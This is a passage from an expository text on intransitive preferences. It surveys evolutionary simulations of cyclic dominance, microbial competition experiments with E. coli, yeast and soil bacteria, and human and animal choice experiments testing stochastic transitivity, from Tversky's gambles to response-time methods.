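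Cebra and Strang first used three standard games with two actions each. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the stag hunt, two players can catch a stag together, or either can take a smaller but safer catch alone. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. A competitor's only trait is the probability that it takes the first of the two actions.

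For each pair of strategies, Cebra and Strang started a population with half its members playing each strategy, and let them reproduce according to their payoffs until only one strategy was left. They measured one strategy's advantage over the other as its probability of taking over, minus one-half. They did not compare expected payoffs because, with a single trait, that would always give additive preferences and leave no cycles to study.

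| Game | Where the population settled | Generations needed | Final cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | At a limit of the trait | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Around a 27% chance of hunting the stag | About 100 | About 1% |
| Chicken | Mostly swerving, with a second group that always swerves | Nearly 250 | About 10% |

(The supplement describes the final population in the prisoner's dilemma as always cooperating. With the payoffs and trait as defined in the main text, its end point of zero means always defecting. Either way, the trait reaches a limit, where the theorem predicts that cycles vanish fastest.)

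In chicken, the cyclic share rose steeply before it fell. When Cebra and Strang made the random changes between parent and child ten times larger, the share stayed at about 40 per cent. Larger changes keep the population diverse. The advantage function for chicken also has a sharp cusp, and competitors near the cusp must be especially similar for the function to look linear.

The second set of experiments used randomly generated games, with four traits in the standard setting. The advantage function was a sum of linear terms, which are additive, and products of sine and cosine waves, which produce all the cycles. Increasing the weight of the waves made the game rougher. In the standard setting, with equal weights, the cyclic share quickly fell almost to zero. In their first version of these experiments, Cebra and Strang had found that rougher games stayed more cyclic during evolution. But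 even in games made only of waves, where the starting population was entirely cyclic, the cyclic share fell to 6 per cent by the last generation.

Changing the method of selection mostly affected how fast cycles disappeared. They disappeared fastest when only the top 10 per cent could reproduce, because the population then became uniform sooner. Only making the differences between parents and children larger kept the random games from becoming transitive.

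Cebra and Strang also tested the exception to their theorem, an equilibrium where no small change in several interacting traits brings an advantage. They simulated 20,000 competitors with two traits each, who copied more successful competitors. The cyclic share settled at the value the theory predicts instead of disappearing.

The hierarchies in these experiments exist among the survivors. The rules of the game don't change, so a new, varied population would bring the cycles back. In the terms used for preferences, the final populations are currently transitive but potentially intransitive. Klimenko's population is too during its calm phases, but its climb leads to a region where a distant, cautious competitor can beat it, and mutations eventually produce such a competitor.

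### Mutants that resemble their parents

Cycles may also be rare because they seldom form. Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020), in *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, simulated populations that start with one type and gain new types by mutation. Individuals give birth and die at fixed background rates, and they can also die in competition. An individual of type i that meets one of type j dies at the rate

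d(i,j) = a + e^(−A(i,j)),

where A(i,j) is the payoff to i from meeting j. Higher payoffs therefore mean fewer deaths. The constant a is a small death rate that no payoff can remove, and it keeps the population from growing without limit.

About one birth in 100,000 produces a new type. Its payoffs are its parent's plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and other types' payoffs against it are their payoffs against its parent plus the same kind of noise. As types with higher payoffs spread, the population grows and mutants appear more often. Cycles need this rapid supply of mutants because the third type has to arise before the second eliminates the first.

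One type dominates another if it has the higher payoff against both types, so only the dominant type can invade when rare. In some pairs, the types instead coexist or each prevents the other from invading, so Park and colleagues counted only triplets in which one type dominates the other in every pair. Of 5,000 simulated populations, 4,889 survived. In the long run, about 3.3 per cent of the counted triplets were cycles, and the rest were hierarchies.

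| How the three types arise | Cycles among dominance triplets |
|---|---|
| A coin toss decides each pair | 25% |
| All payoffs are independent random numbers | 7.7% |
| Two unrelated types and a mutant of one of them | About 2% |
| Evolution in the model | 3.3% |

The drop from 25 to 7.7 per cent has nothing to do with evolution. It occurs because a type's payoff against itself affects its relations with both of the others. Consider the three payoffs that the types get against a given type:

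- For the top type in a hierarchy, its own payoff must be the highest of the three, which has a probability of 1/3.
- For the bottom type, its own payoff must be the lowest, which also has a probability of 1/3.
- For the middle type, its own payoff must lie between the other two, with those two in the right order. This has a probability of 1/6.

Any one hierarchy therefore has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/54. In a cycle, every type is in the middle type's position, so any one cycle has a probability of (1/6)³ = 1/216. There are six possible hierarchies and two possible cycles, so cycles account for 1/13 of the total probability, or 7.7 per cent.

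The further drop comes from inheritance. A parent, its mutant and a third type can form a cycle only if the third type dominates one of the first two and loses to the other. But a mutant has nearly the same payoffs as its parent, so it usually has the same relation to the third type.

Cycles and hierarchies both lasted for five further mutations on average, though a few hierarchies lasted longer than any cycle would be expected to. Cycles are therefore rare in the model because they form less often, not because they break up sooner. Park and colleagues also found that cycles were more common when the three lineages had acquired most of their mutations after separating. The proportion of cycles could range from less than 0.1 per cent to 16.7 per cent, depending on the family tree.

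The result barely changed when Park and colleagues doubled the constant a. Their simulations let every individual meet every other, and they note that cycles might form more often if individuals met only their neighbours. They also expect more cycles between species than within one, because a species that arrives by migration is less closely related to the residents than a new mutant is. The figure of one in 30 therefore applies to a well-mixed population whose new types all arise by mutation, and it could be very different for a community assembled by migration.

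## Evolution experiments with microbes

Biologists can freeze a sample of an evolving microbe, thaw it years later, and grow it in the same flask as its descendants. They can therefore check whether a strain that outcompetes the previous generation also outcompetes the first. Here one strain is "preferred" to another if its share grows when the two are cultured together.

### Twenty thousand generations of E. coli

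In a long-running experiment, twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* evolve from one common ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. They measure fitness by letting two strains share a flask for a day and dividing one strain's growth rate by the other's. On average, the bacteria grew 1.48 times as fast as the ancestor after 5,000 generations, and only 1.72 times as fast after 20,000.

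The slowdown may be real, or each generation may have kept improving on the one before as fast as ever while comparisons with the ancestor failed to show it. De Visser and Lenski (2002), in *Long-term experimental evolution in Escherichia coli. XI. Rejection of non-transitive interactions*, worked out what each explanation predicts. Their supplement, *Fitness values and defining features of the transitive and non-transitive models* (2002), gives the figures.

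| Generation | Fitness against the ancestor (both models) | Against the bacteria of 5,000 generations earlier: transitive model | Non-transitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.62 | 1.09 | 1.48 |
| 15,000 | 1.69 | 1.04 | 1.48 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 1.02 | 1.48 |

Multiplying the relative fitnesses from the four steps gives 1.72 in the transitive model and 4.80 in the non-transitive model. The logarithm of relative fitness is a graded preference, and the transitive model makes it additive. The non-transitive model, despite its name, contains no cycle, since every later sample beats every earlier one. Its preferences are not additive, as in the running example, where C beats B by 1 and B beats A by 1, but C beats A by only 1.

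De Visser and Lenski tested one of the twelve populations. They thawed 21 samples, taken every 1,000 generations from 0 to 20,000, and grew each against five clones, one each from generations 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000. The clones carried a harmless mutation that let the researchers tell the two competitors apart when they counted colonies. They repeated each pairing three times, for a total of 315 competitions.

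If the logarithms are additive, plotting the fitness of the 21 samples against each clone should give five parallel curves. The curves were nearly parallel. Differences between samples and between clones explained over 93 per cent of the variation, while departures from parallel explained less than 2 per cent, no more than chance would produce (P = 0.88). The sum of the gains over the four 5,000-generation steps also agreed with the total gain over the ancestor and clearly contradicted the non-transitive model, so the slowdown in evolution was real.

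The test was strong enough to reject a model that predicts 1.48 where the other predicts 1.02, but it could have missed small discrepancies in a few pairings. The scatter between repeats implies a standard error of about 4 per cent in the average for each pairing, and departures of that size would have been hard to detect. De Visser and Lenski claim only that non-transitive effects were absent or too weak to explain the slowdown. They also note that the experiment's designers chose a uniform environment with little glucose partly to keep such effects out, and that in another of the twelve populations two types coexist because each does better when it is rare.

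### Small departures from one scale

Later, more precise measurements did find small departures. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) introduced five beneficial mutations from the early generations of the same experiment into the ancestor, singly and in pairs. They labelled the strains with fluorescent proteins and started competitions with each strain at about 1, 20, 80 or 99 per cent of the mixture, whereas De Visser and Lenski had always started with equal parts.

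In about 80 per cent of the pairs, a strain's advantage depended on how common the strain was, and the advantage usually shrank as the strain spread. Some trios also violated additivity, typically by around 20 per cent per daily growth cycle. Since the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in a day, this is about 4 per cent in the ratio of growth rates. That is roughly the standard error for a single pairing in 2002, so the two experiments are compatible.

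Ascensao and colleagues trace part of the effect to the food supply. When a fast strain is in the majority, the glucose runs out sooner, so differences in growth rate have less time to act. Suppose strains A, B and C grow at rates 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and growth stops once the majority strain has multiplied a hundredfold. If A is in the majority, growth lasts 4.6 time units. In that time, a few cells of B gain 0.46 on A (measured in the natural logarithm of their ratio), and a few cells of C gain 0.92. If B is in the majority, growth lasts only 4.2 units, and a few cells of C gain 0.42 on B. B's gain on A and C's gain on B add up to 0.88, which is less than the 0.92 that C gains on A directly.

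This kind of competition for food breaks additivity, but the faster strain always gains, so the ranking C, B, A still holds. In at least two pairs, however, each strain gained on the other when rare, so neither won at every starting share. Something besides the shared glucose must have caused that.

### A yeast that loses to its ancestor

Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a cycle along a single line of descent. They had expected a clone from generation 1,000 of a yeast experiment to beat its ancestor, but it lost. They then compared three clones from that population: Early (generation 0), Intermediate (generation 335) and Late (generation 1,000).

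The cause was a virus that lives inside yeast cells and passes from mother to daughter. Cells with this "killer virus" release a toxin that kills other yeast, and the virus also makes its host immune to the toxin. The population changed in two steps:

1. By generation 335, three mutations had spread in the yeast's own DNA. One of them, in the gene *YUR1*, gives an advantage of about 4.6 per cent by itself. The virus had meanwhile lost the ability to make toxin, but it still gave immunity.
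2. By generation 1,000, ten more mutations had spread in the yeast's DNA, including one in *STE4* that is worth about 2.6 per cent. The virus no longer gave immunity either, which did no harm, because no cell in the population was making toxin any more.

When Buskirk and colleagues revived the ancestor, they brought back the toxin.

| Contest | Advantage of the later clone | Effect of the toxin |
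|---|---|---|
| Intermediate against Early | 3.8% | None: Early makes it, but Intermediate is immune |
| Late against Intermediate | 1.2% | None: neither makes it |
| Late against Early | Often negative, though the two steps add up to 5.0% | Early makes it, and Late is not immune |
| Late against Early without the virus | 4.3% | None: neither makes it |

In the decisive control, shown in the last row, the researchers removed the virus from the Early clone. Late then beat Early at every starting share, by nearly the margin predicted from the two steps. The yeast's own DNA had therefore improved along something close to a single scale, and the toxin reversed only the comparison between Early and Late.

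A virus can lose its ability to kill because the hundred or so viral particles in each cell compete with one another. Buskirk and colleagues mated the ancestor with yeast that carried a defective virus, so that the offspring contained both kinds, and then regrew each line from a single cell seven times. Every line lost the ability to kill. The change had no measurable effect on the yeast's fitness. A virus-free ancestor was equally fit whether it was given the Intermediate clone's virus or the original one. Selection thus favoured faster-growing yeast and, separately, viruses that multiplied better inside the cell, and yeast with both changes could lose to the ancestor.

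The outcome of the third contest also depends on the starting mixture. More Early cells make more toxin, so Late loses when Early is common but wins if its own share starts high enough. The three contests form a cycle only for mixtures in which Early wins. That cycle is real by the standard applied earlier to the manager of the burning site, because the liquid and the temperature are the same in all three contests and the toxin comes from one of the competitors.

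A biologist who followed only the living population would have seen steady improvement. This is a documented case of what Klimenko calls hidden degradation. The yeast lost an immunity that made no difference against any living competitor, much as the turbine makers in his example gave up safety margins that buyers hardly noticed.

About half of the 142 populations descended from the same ancestor had lost some or all of their ability to kill by generation 1,000. Buskirk and colleagues conclude that the potential for such cycles is common. But only about a tenth of the populations had also lost immunity, which left them vulnerable to the ancestor's toxin. The full set of contests comes from a single population.

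### The claim of 1983

In 1983, Paquin and Adams had already reported the same pattern in yeast grown in chemostats, vessels with a constant inflow of fresh medium. Each isolate beat the one before it, yet fitness against the ancestor sometimes fell. De Visser and Lenski cite this as a case of non-transitive competition. They note that nobody identified the mechanism, but suspect that waste products building up in the liquid affected the contests.

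Buskirk and colleagues doubt that the isolates were ancestors and descendants. Their argument rests on the timing of the takeovers, not on new tests of the old strains. Paquin and Adams counted four successive takeovers in 245 generations in one kind of yeast, and six in 305 generations in another. The strongest mutations known under such conditions give an advantage of about 30 per cent, and even those need at least 150 generations to take over a population of four billion cells. Biologists now know that many mutants spread at once in large populations, whereas in 1983 they assumed that one mutant replaced the whole population before the next appeared. Buskirk and colleagues therefore think that the isolates came from branches living side by side. If they are right, the 1983 contests may still have been intransitive, but those contests don't show a lineage losing to its own ancestor.

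### Toxins and cycles among coexisting strains

The best-known cycle among microbes also depends on a toxin. Some *E. coli* produce colicins, proteins that kill related bacteria. The review *Spatial structure* (2026) describes the three strains involved. Producers kill sensitive cells. Sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth. Resistant cells outgrow producers because making the toxin slows the producers' growth.

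*Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* reports that the sensitive strain grew fastest and the toxin producer slowest in all three nutrient mixtures tested. Growth alone would therefore rank the strains transitively, but the toxin lets the producer beat the sensitive strain, which turns the ranking into a cycle. The three yeast clones have the same structure, with Early as the producer, Intermediate as the resistant strain and Late as the sensitive one. However, the *E. coli* strains differ in growth because producing or resisting the toxin slows them, whereas in the yeast any such effect was too small to detect and unrelated mutations supplied the advantage.

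In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale tested whether a colicin cycle keeps all three strains alive. On plates where the colonies stayed in place, patches of each strain spread into patches of the strain it could displace, and all three survived the week-long experiment. In shaken flasks, the producers wiped out the sensitive cells, and the resistant cells then displaced the producers. The cycle thus led to a single winner, as a hierarchy would, but the winner was the strain with the middle growth rate.

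Such cycles seem to be rare among bacteria that researchers have not selected for their toxins. For *Co-occurring soil bacteria exhibit a robust competitive hierarchy* (2017), Higgins, Friedman and colleagues grew 20 strains of soil bacteria in pairs. Park and colleagues put the number of cyclic triplets in this experiment at 3 out of almost 1,000, and their own simulations also produced few cycles. The strains' competitive hierarchy held in several environments. When Higgins and colleagues grew all 20 strains together, only three survived, all among the strongest competitors in pairs.

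A hierarchy need not have a single best strain. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* reports no rock-paper-scissors triplets among another set of strains, which fell into seven levels. But six strains shared the top level, and none of them could invade another. Whichever strain is already established persists, much as the yeast ancestor does when it is common.

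The newest evidence comes from *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* (Granada Agudelo, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026), which studied nine strains of bacteria that live in the root nodules of a legume and supply it with nitrogen. The researchers inoculated seedlings with each of the 36 possible pairs and measured each strain's DNA in the nodules after 28 days. The strains formed a hierarchy without cycles, although the winner of some pairs changed between repeats. A strain's rank in the pairs also predicted its rank in a mixture of eight strains, with a correlation of 0.93. In a mixture of six closely related strains the correlation was 0.94, but three different strains came first in different repeats.

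Verdú, Alcántara and colleagues (2023) object that tests of pairs can't capture competition in natural soil, where they think hierarchies and cycles operate together. But diversity alone is weak evidence for hidden cycles. Stable laboratory communities often contain many pairs in which one species eliminates the other when only those two are grown together. The weaker species can survive in the full community because other species suppress its rival. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi, 2026) shows that models with random interactions between pairs reproduce this pattern without cycles.

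### From contests to choices

The number of generations does not reliably predict how long a single fitness scale will remain accurate. In *E. coli*, one scale was accurate to within a few per cent for 20,000 generations, but in yeast the clones could no longer be ranked consistently within 1,000. Shared food caused slight departures from the scale without changing the ranking. The toxins overturned the ranking because they let one competitor directly harm another that had no protection.

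The mechanism has no close counterpart in most human choices, because options on a menu don't usually harm one another. A person choosing between two mugs also faces nothing like a starting mixture. The nearest parallel is Maurice, but his case depends on whether staying at home counts as one option or two. That question doesn't arise for the yeast clones, since the same frozen clone enters every contest. The rarity of cycles in soil bacteria reflects how those bacteria compete, so it doesn't show that cycles are rare when people weigh price against quality.

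The experimental design carries over better. A buyer who compares each new model only with the last one can lose a feature that none of the recent models has, just as the yeast lost its immunity. Offering the original model to the man who kept adding accessories to his car would be the equivalent of thawing the ancestor.

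## Choice experiments with people and animals

Someone who chooses coffee over tea today may choose tea tomorrow, so three choices that form a cycle may come from mistakes or changing tastes rather than a cyclic preference. Experiments that repeat every choice suggest that some people have cyclic preferences, mainly among lotteries that researchers designed to produce them. Hunger or an unfamiliar setting can also produce cyclic choices, even when preferences at each moment are transitive.

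### Transitivity when choices vary

Let P(A,B) be the share of times someone chooses A over B. Tversky counted A as preferred to B if P(A,B) is more than one-half, which makes transitivity a condition on frequencies. Psychologists use three versions of this condition, and a separate condition called the triangle inequality.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(A,B) and P(B,C) are at least 1/2, so is P(A,C) |
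| Moderate stochastic transitivity | In the same case, P(A,C) is at least the smaller of the two |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | In the same case, P(A,C) is at least the larger of the two |
| Triangle inequality | P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) lies between 1 and 2 |

Sensible people violate the strong version. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes someone who is indifferent between trips to Rome and Paris and picks each half the time. She always chooses Rome plus $1 over Rome alone, but chooses it over Paris only half the time. The strong version requires her to choose it over Paris every time, while the moderate version allows her to choose it only half the time. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, capture such cases by dividing the difference in utility by a measure of how unlike the options are. An extra dollar is then enough to determine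 the choice between two trips to Rome, but not the choice between Rome and Paris. They find that moderately transitive models predict new choices better than models that are only weakly transitive.

The weak version can fail even if a person has a transitive order at every moment, as the canteen customer's pooled preferences showed. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a similar example. A student offers his dissertation adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and she always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

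Her frequencies add up to exactly 2, so they satisfy the triangle inequality. So do those of anyone who follows a strict order in each choice, even if the order changes between choices, as long as the mix of orders is the same for every pair. A strict order agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because agreeing with all three or none would make a cycle. The sum of the frequencies is the average number of these statements that the person's orders agree with, so it lies between 1 and 2.

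Suppose an adviser chooses A over B in 90 per cent of cases, B over C in 90 per cent and A over C in 70 per cent. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but they can't come from a mixture of strict transitive orders. Any such order includes at most two of the rankings A over B, B over C and C over A, so the probabilities of those three choices can't add up to more than 2. His add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1.

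They could still come from a single order and some mistakes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, give the example of someone who always prefers A to B and B to C, but errs in 5 per cent of choices between A and B or B and C, and in 25 per cent of choices between A and C. Her sum is 2.15. Birnbaum gives an example of the opposite error. A person has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A a third of the time, the reverse cycle a third of the time, and the order A, B, C the rest of the time. Then P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(A,C) are all 2/3, which satisfies all four conditions, although her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

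### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 Tversky offered students five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a probability 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. The expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Students saw the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and pick the one with the higher payoff, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and pick e.

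Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight who showed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the expected direction, and he judged the violations statistically significant for five. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

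Changing the spacing of the gambles made the pattern less common. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in payoff smaller.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. Weak stochastic transitivity sets limits on the frequencies instead of fixing their values. When the data break a limit, the best-fitting frequencies lie exactly on it, so the usual chi-squared distribution no longer applies. With the correct distribution, only one student's violation was significant.

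### Testing for a mixture of orders

Regenwetter and colleagues also tested whether people might follow a mixture of strict orders, as Jim's adviser does. For up to five options, such a mixture exists exactly when every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality. Six of Tversky's eight students violated it for at least one set, but only one student's violations were statistically significant. The first student's largest sum was 2.15. If he followed a mixture of orders, chance would produce deviations as large as his about a third of the time.

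They also reanalysed more than 20 other studies. Of 107 data sets pooled across participants, 12 fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. But pooled data are a weak test, because a minority with cyclic preferences can easily go undetected among people with different transitive orders.

For a stronger test, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without selecting them for intransitivity. Each student again chose 20 times between every two gambles in a set. There were three sets: modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles, cash gambles with equal expected values, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequality in both cash sets, and none did in the prize set.

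The experiment also shows why counting cycles is misleading. In each round of the first cash set, a student chose once from each pair of gambles, which gives ten groups of three to check for cycles. Over 20 rounds, one student's choices contained 39 cycles and still fitted a mixture of orders perfectly, while the student who violated the inequality had only 29.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Thomas Waite on grey jays and found significant violations of transitivity in four of 12 birds. They found none in a comparable experiment with five people.

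In simulations, their test rejected 77 per cent of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives to a mixture of orders. But it can't detect someone like the person in Birnbaum's example, whose opposite cycles largely cancel out. It also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, as if she drew a new order at random each time. If her orders persist for days, her choices carry less information than the test assumes.

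### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked for cycles among lotteries based on the same principle as Klimenko's dice. One of their sets contained three lotteries, each with three equally likely payoffs:

- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 in every case.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

X beats Y with probability 2/3, Y beats Z with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always chooses the more likely winner therefore has the cyclic preferences X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X.

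A hundred students at the University of Warwick made all three choices in 11 such sets, then made them again after other tasks. Cycles made up about 26 per cent of the results across ten of the sets, and about 60 per cent in one of those ten, the set above. They made up 6 per cent in the remaining set, a control modelled on older experiments. But nearly three-quarters of the cycles in the ten sets ran in the unexpected direction, with Y chosen over X, Z over Y, and X over Z.

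Changes in a person's preference order can hardly explain cycles in 60 per cent of cases. If she draws an order independently for each choice, cycles are most likely when her frequencies match those of Jim's adviser. The chance of a cycle in either direction is then (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Allowing for mistakes raises the maximum to one-half, but only someone who guesses on one pair and always answers the other two the same way would reach it.

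Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries. Anyone who ranks Y first must prefer it to Z, so if the same mixture of transitive orders produced both the choices and the rankings, students could not rank Y first more often than they chose it over Z. They chose Y over Z in 35.5 per cent of choices but ranked it first in 48.5 per cent of rankings. Of the 129 choices of Z over Y, the rankings, which also included X, reversed 97.

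This resembles the change in subscription choices when a third offer appears. In three of the sets, the pooled choices form a strict majority cycle. Klimenko's average standing correctly predicts the favourite in all three, since the lottery with the best average margin over the others was also the one that students most often ranked first.

In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) used the repeated choices to separate mistakes from preferences. His model assumes that true preferences stay the same within a session, so a student answers the same question differently only by mistake. If she errs with probability e, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). For example, if 18 per cent of repeated answers differ, the implied error rate is 10 per cent. The model estimates an error rate for each of the three pairs and the share of students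 whose true preferences follow each of the eight possible patterns.

Birnbaum found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, with estimated shares of 51, 34 and 38 per cent. The majorities form a cycle in only these three sets, and all three cycles run in the unexpected direction. The 51 per cent estimate, for the set above, is the least reliable because the model fits that set badly. Thirty-three students showed the cycle only the first time and 13 only the second, so ranking the lotteries between the two times may have changed their preferences. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that Birnbaum's results generally support the original evidence.

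Regret may explain the direction of the cycles. In regret theory, one large disappointment counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Birnbaum shows that a model of this kind can produce the observed cycle if people compare the amounts in matching positions on the screen, but not if they treat the lotteries as independent, which they were.

In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum gave 22 people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven had cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 changed their true preferences during the experiment. For 21 of the 22, choices tended to differ more between sessions that were further apart. This is evidence against the independence that the test for mixtures assumes.

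Cycles are much rarer with other lotteries. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, tested a different explanation, that people simplify gambles before choosing, and found very few people, if any, with truly intransitive preferences. Recent work still treats violations as rare and disputed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) links transitivity to evaluating each option as a whole, which always produces transitive preferences in Tversky's theory.

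### Using response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues separate preference from noise by measuring how quickly people choose. They assume that a person comparing x with y feels some advantage v of x over y, which varies from trial to trial. She chooses x if v is positive and y if v is negative, and she decides faster the further v is from zero. Her underlying preference is the average of v.

For any such quantity,

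average of v = ∫ [Pr(v > s) − Pr(v < −s)] ds, over all s from 0 upwards.

Each strength s corresponds to a time limit, because she decides within that limit whenever the advantage is larger than s. So Pr(v > s) is the share of trials in which she chooses x within the limit, and Pr(v < −s) is the share in which she chooses y within it. If she chooses x at least as often as y within every time limit, the average of v can't be negative. A researcher can infer this without knowing which time limit corresponds to which strength.

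Suppose a participant chooses x over y 12 times and y over x 8 times. If every choice of y was slower than every choice of x, we can infer that she prefers x. If the eight fastest choices were all for y, we can't infer which she prefers, because a few strong feelings in favour of y might outweigh many weak ones in favour of x. To confirm a cyclic preference, researchers must be able to infer every preference in the loop.

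They applied the method to lottery experiments that other researchers published in 2010 and 2015. A loop here means any closed chain of options, whether or not the preferences along it are cyclic.

| | 2015 data | 2010 data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Choices per participant | 960 | 200 |
| Loops in which they could infer every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops with cyclic preferences | 19% | 14% |
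| Share of violations of weak stochastic transitivity that they confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The often-quoted figures of 19 and 14 per cent thus refer only to loops in which the method could infer every preference. Most of the observed violations could be either noise or real cycles.

The 2024 revision of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani) adds a simpler check using decision times. Noise should matter most in slow decisions, when a person is close to indifferent. But in 54 per cent of the violations in the 2015 data and 90 per cent of those in the 2010 data, every decision in the cycle was faster than the participant's median. In a typical cycle, which ran in the opposite direction to those of Tversky's students, people repeatedly accepted a slightly lower payoff for a slightly higher probability, then gave up a lot of probability for a much higher payoff.

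The method allows noise of any shape, provided it averages to zero for every pair. Response speed must also depend only on strength of preference, and not, for example, on which option a person is used to choosing. The inference is certain only if the researcher knows the exact distributions of response times, which she has to estimate from a limited number of repetitions.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model based on transitive preferences can explain the cycles they confirm, even if the preferences change from moment to moment. Their conclusion holds if each momentary preference is additive, because an average of additive preferences is also additive. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose that Jim's adviser, who has a transitive order each day, takes equally long over every choice. At every time limit, she has then chosen A over B twice as often as B over A, and the same is true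 for B over C and C over A. The method would therefore classify her preference as cyclic. Her daily preferences are not additive, because equal times imply equal strengths and, as in the running example, three equal strengths in a transitive order are not additive.

### Hunger and unfamiliar options

The triangle inequality also assumes that the mix of momentary preferences doesn't depend on which pair is on offer. In a 2015 paper cited by Butler and Pogrebna, Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie showed that people with transitive underlying preferences can violate the inequality, and reported an experiment with clear violations. This can happen when people don't know how to value something and use the options in front of them as a guide, as the subscription buyer did, because each pair gives them different information. Whether their choices form a real cycle depends on whether we count an option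 as the same when it is paired with a different alternative.

Hunger can have a similar effect on animals, as Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik showed in 2004 with European starlings. Adding an inferior source of food changed how the birds chose between two better ones, which looked like the decoy effect in human shoppers. But birds have to learn about the options by feeding from them, so the extra option also affected how hungry they were. When the experimenters removed the differences in hunger, the decoy effect disappeared.

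Houston, McNamara and Steer used a mathematical model in 2007 to show that animals can choose intransitively even if they maximise their fitness. Hunger could lead to this, as in the case of a bird that needs 2 grams of food an hour. It can find 6 grams an hour in a rich patch, 3 grams in a poor patch and nothing in a bush. Hawks hunt over both patches, so the bird hides in the bush whenever it has eaten enough.

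| Places available | How the bird spends its time |
|---|---|
| Rich patch and bush | 1/3 in the patch, 2/3 in the bush |
| Poor patch and bush | 2/3 in the patch, 1/3 in the bush |
| Rich patch and poor patch | Always in the rich patch |

Measured by time, the bird prefers the bush to the rich patch, the rich patch to the poor patch, and the poor patch to the bush. The frequencies of these preferences are 2/3, 1 and 2/3, and their sum of 7/3 violates the triangle inequality. Yet the bird's preferences are transitive at every moment. When hungry, it ranks the places rich patch, poor patch, bush, and when full, it ranks them bush, rich patch, poor patch. The poor patch takes longer to satisfy its hunger, so the bird is hungry for more of the time when only the poor patch and the bush are available.

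Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* holds that biology has shown that violations of transitivity can be rational. The bird's behaviour is sensible, since always choosing the bush would starve it and always choosing a patch would needlessly expose it to hawks. But its preferences are cyclic only if we ignore hunger. To show that Waite's jays had cyclic preferences, an experimenter would likewise have to know that they were equally hungry in every comparison.

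### How well a single ranking predicts choices

Even if a person's preferences are transitive at every moment, a single ranking may not describe their choices. Tversky's first student is an extreme case. His choices are statistically compatible with a mixture of transitive orders. But over the whole experiment, he usually chose each of the five gambles over exactly two of the others, so counting majorities leaves all five tied. If we measure the strength of his preference for A over B as P(A,B) − 1/2, the cyclic share is 98 per cent, so the best-fitting ratings explain almost nothing. For the eighth student, the cyclic share is only 8 per cent, and ratings fit the choices well.

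Ranking the gambles by payoff correctly predicts even the first student's usual choice between any two neighbours, but it fails for a and e. His intransitivity is therefore global, like the self-torturer's. If someone tested the ranking only on neighbouring gambles, it would look reliable in all five weekly sessions.

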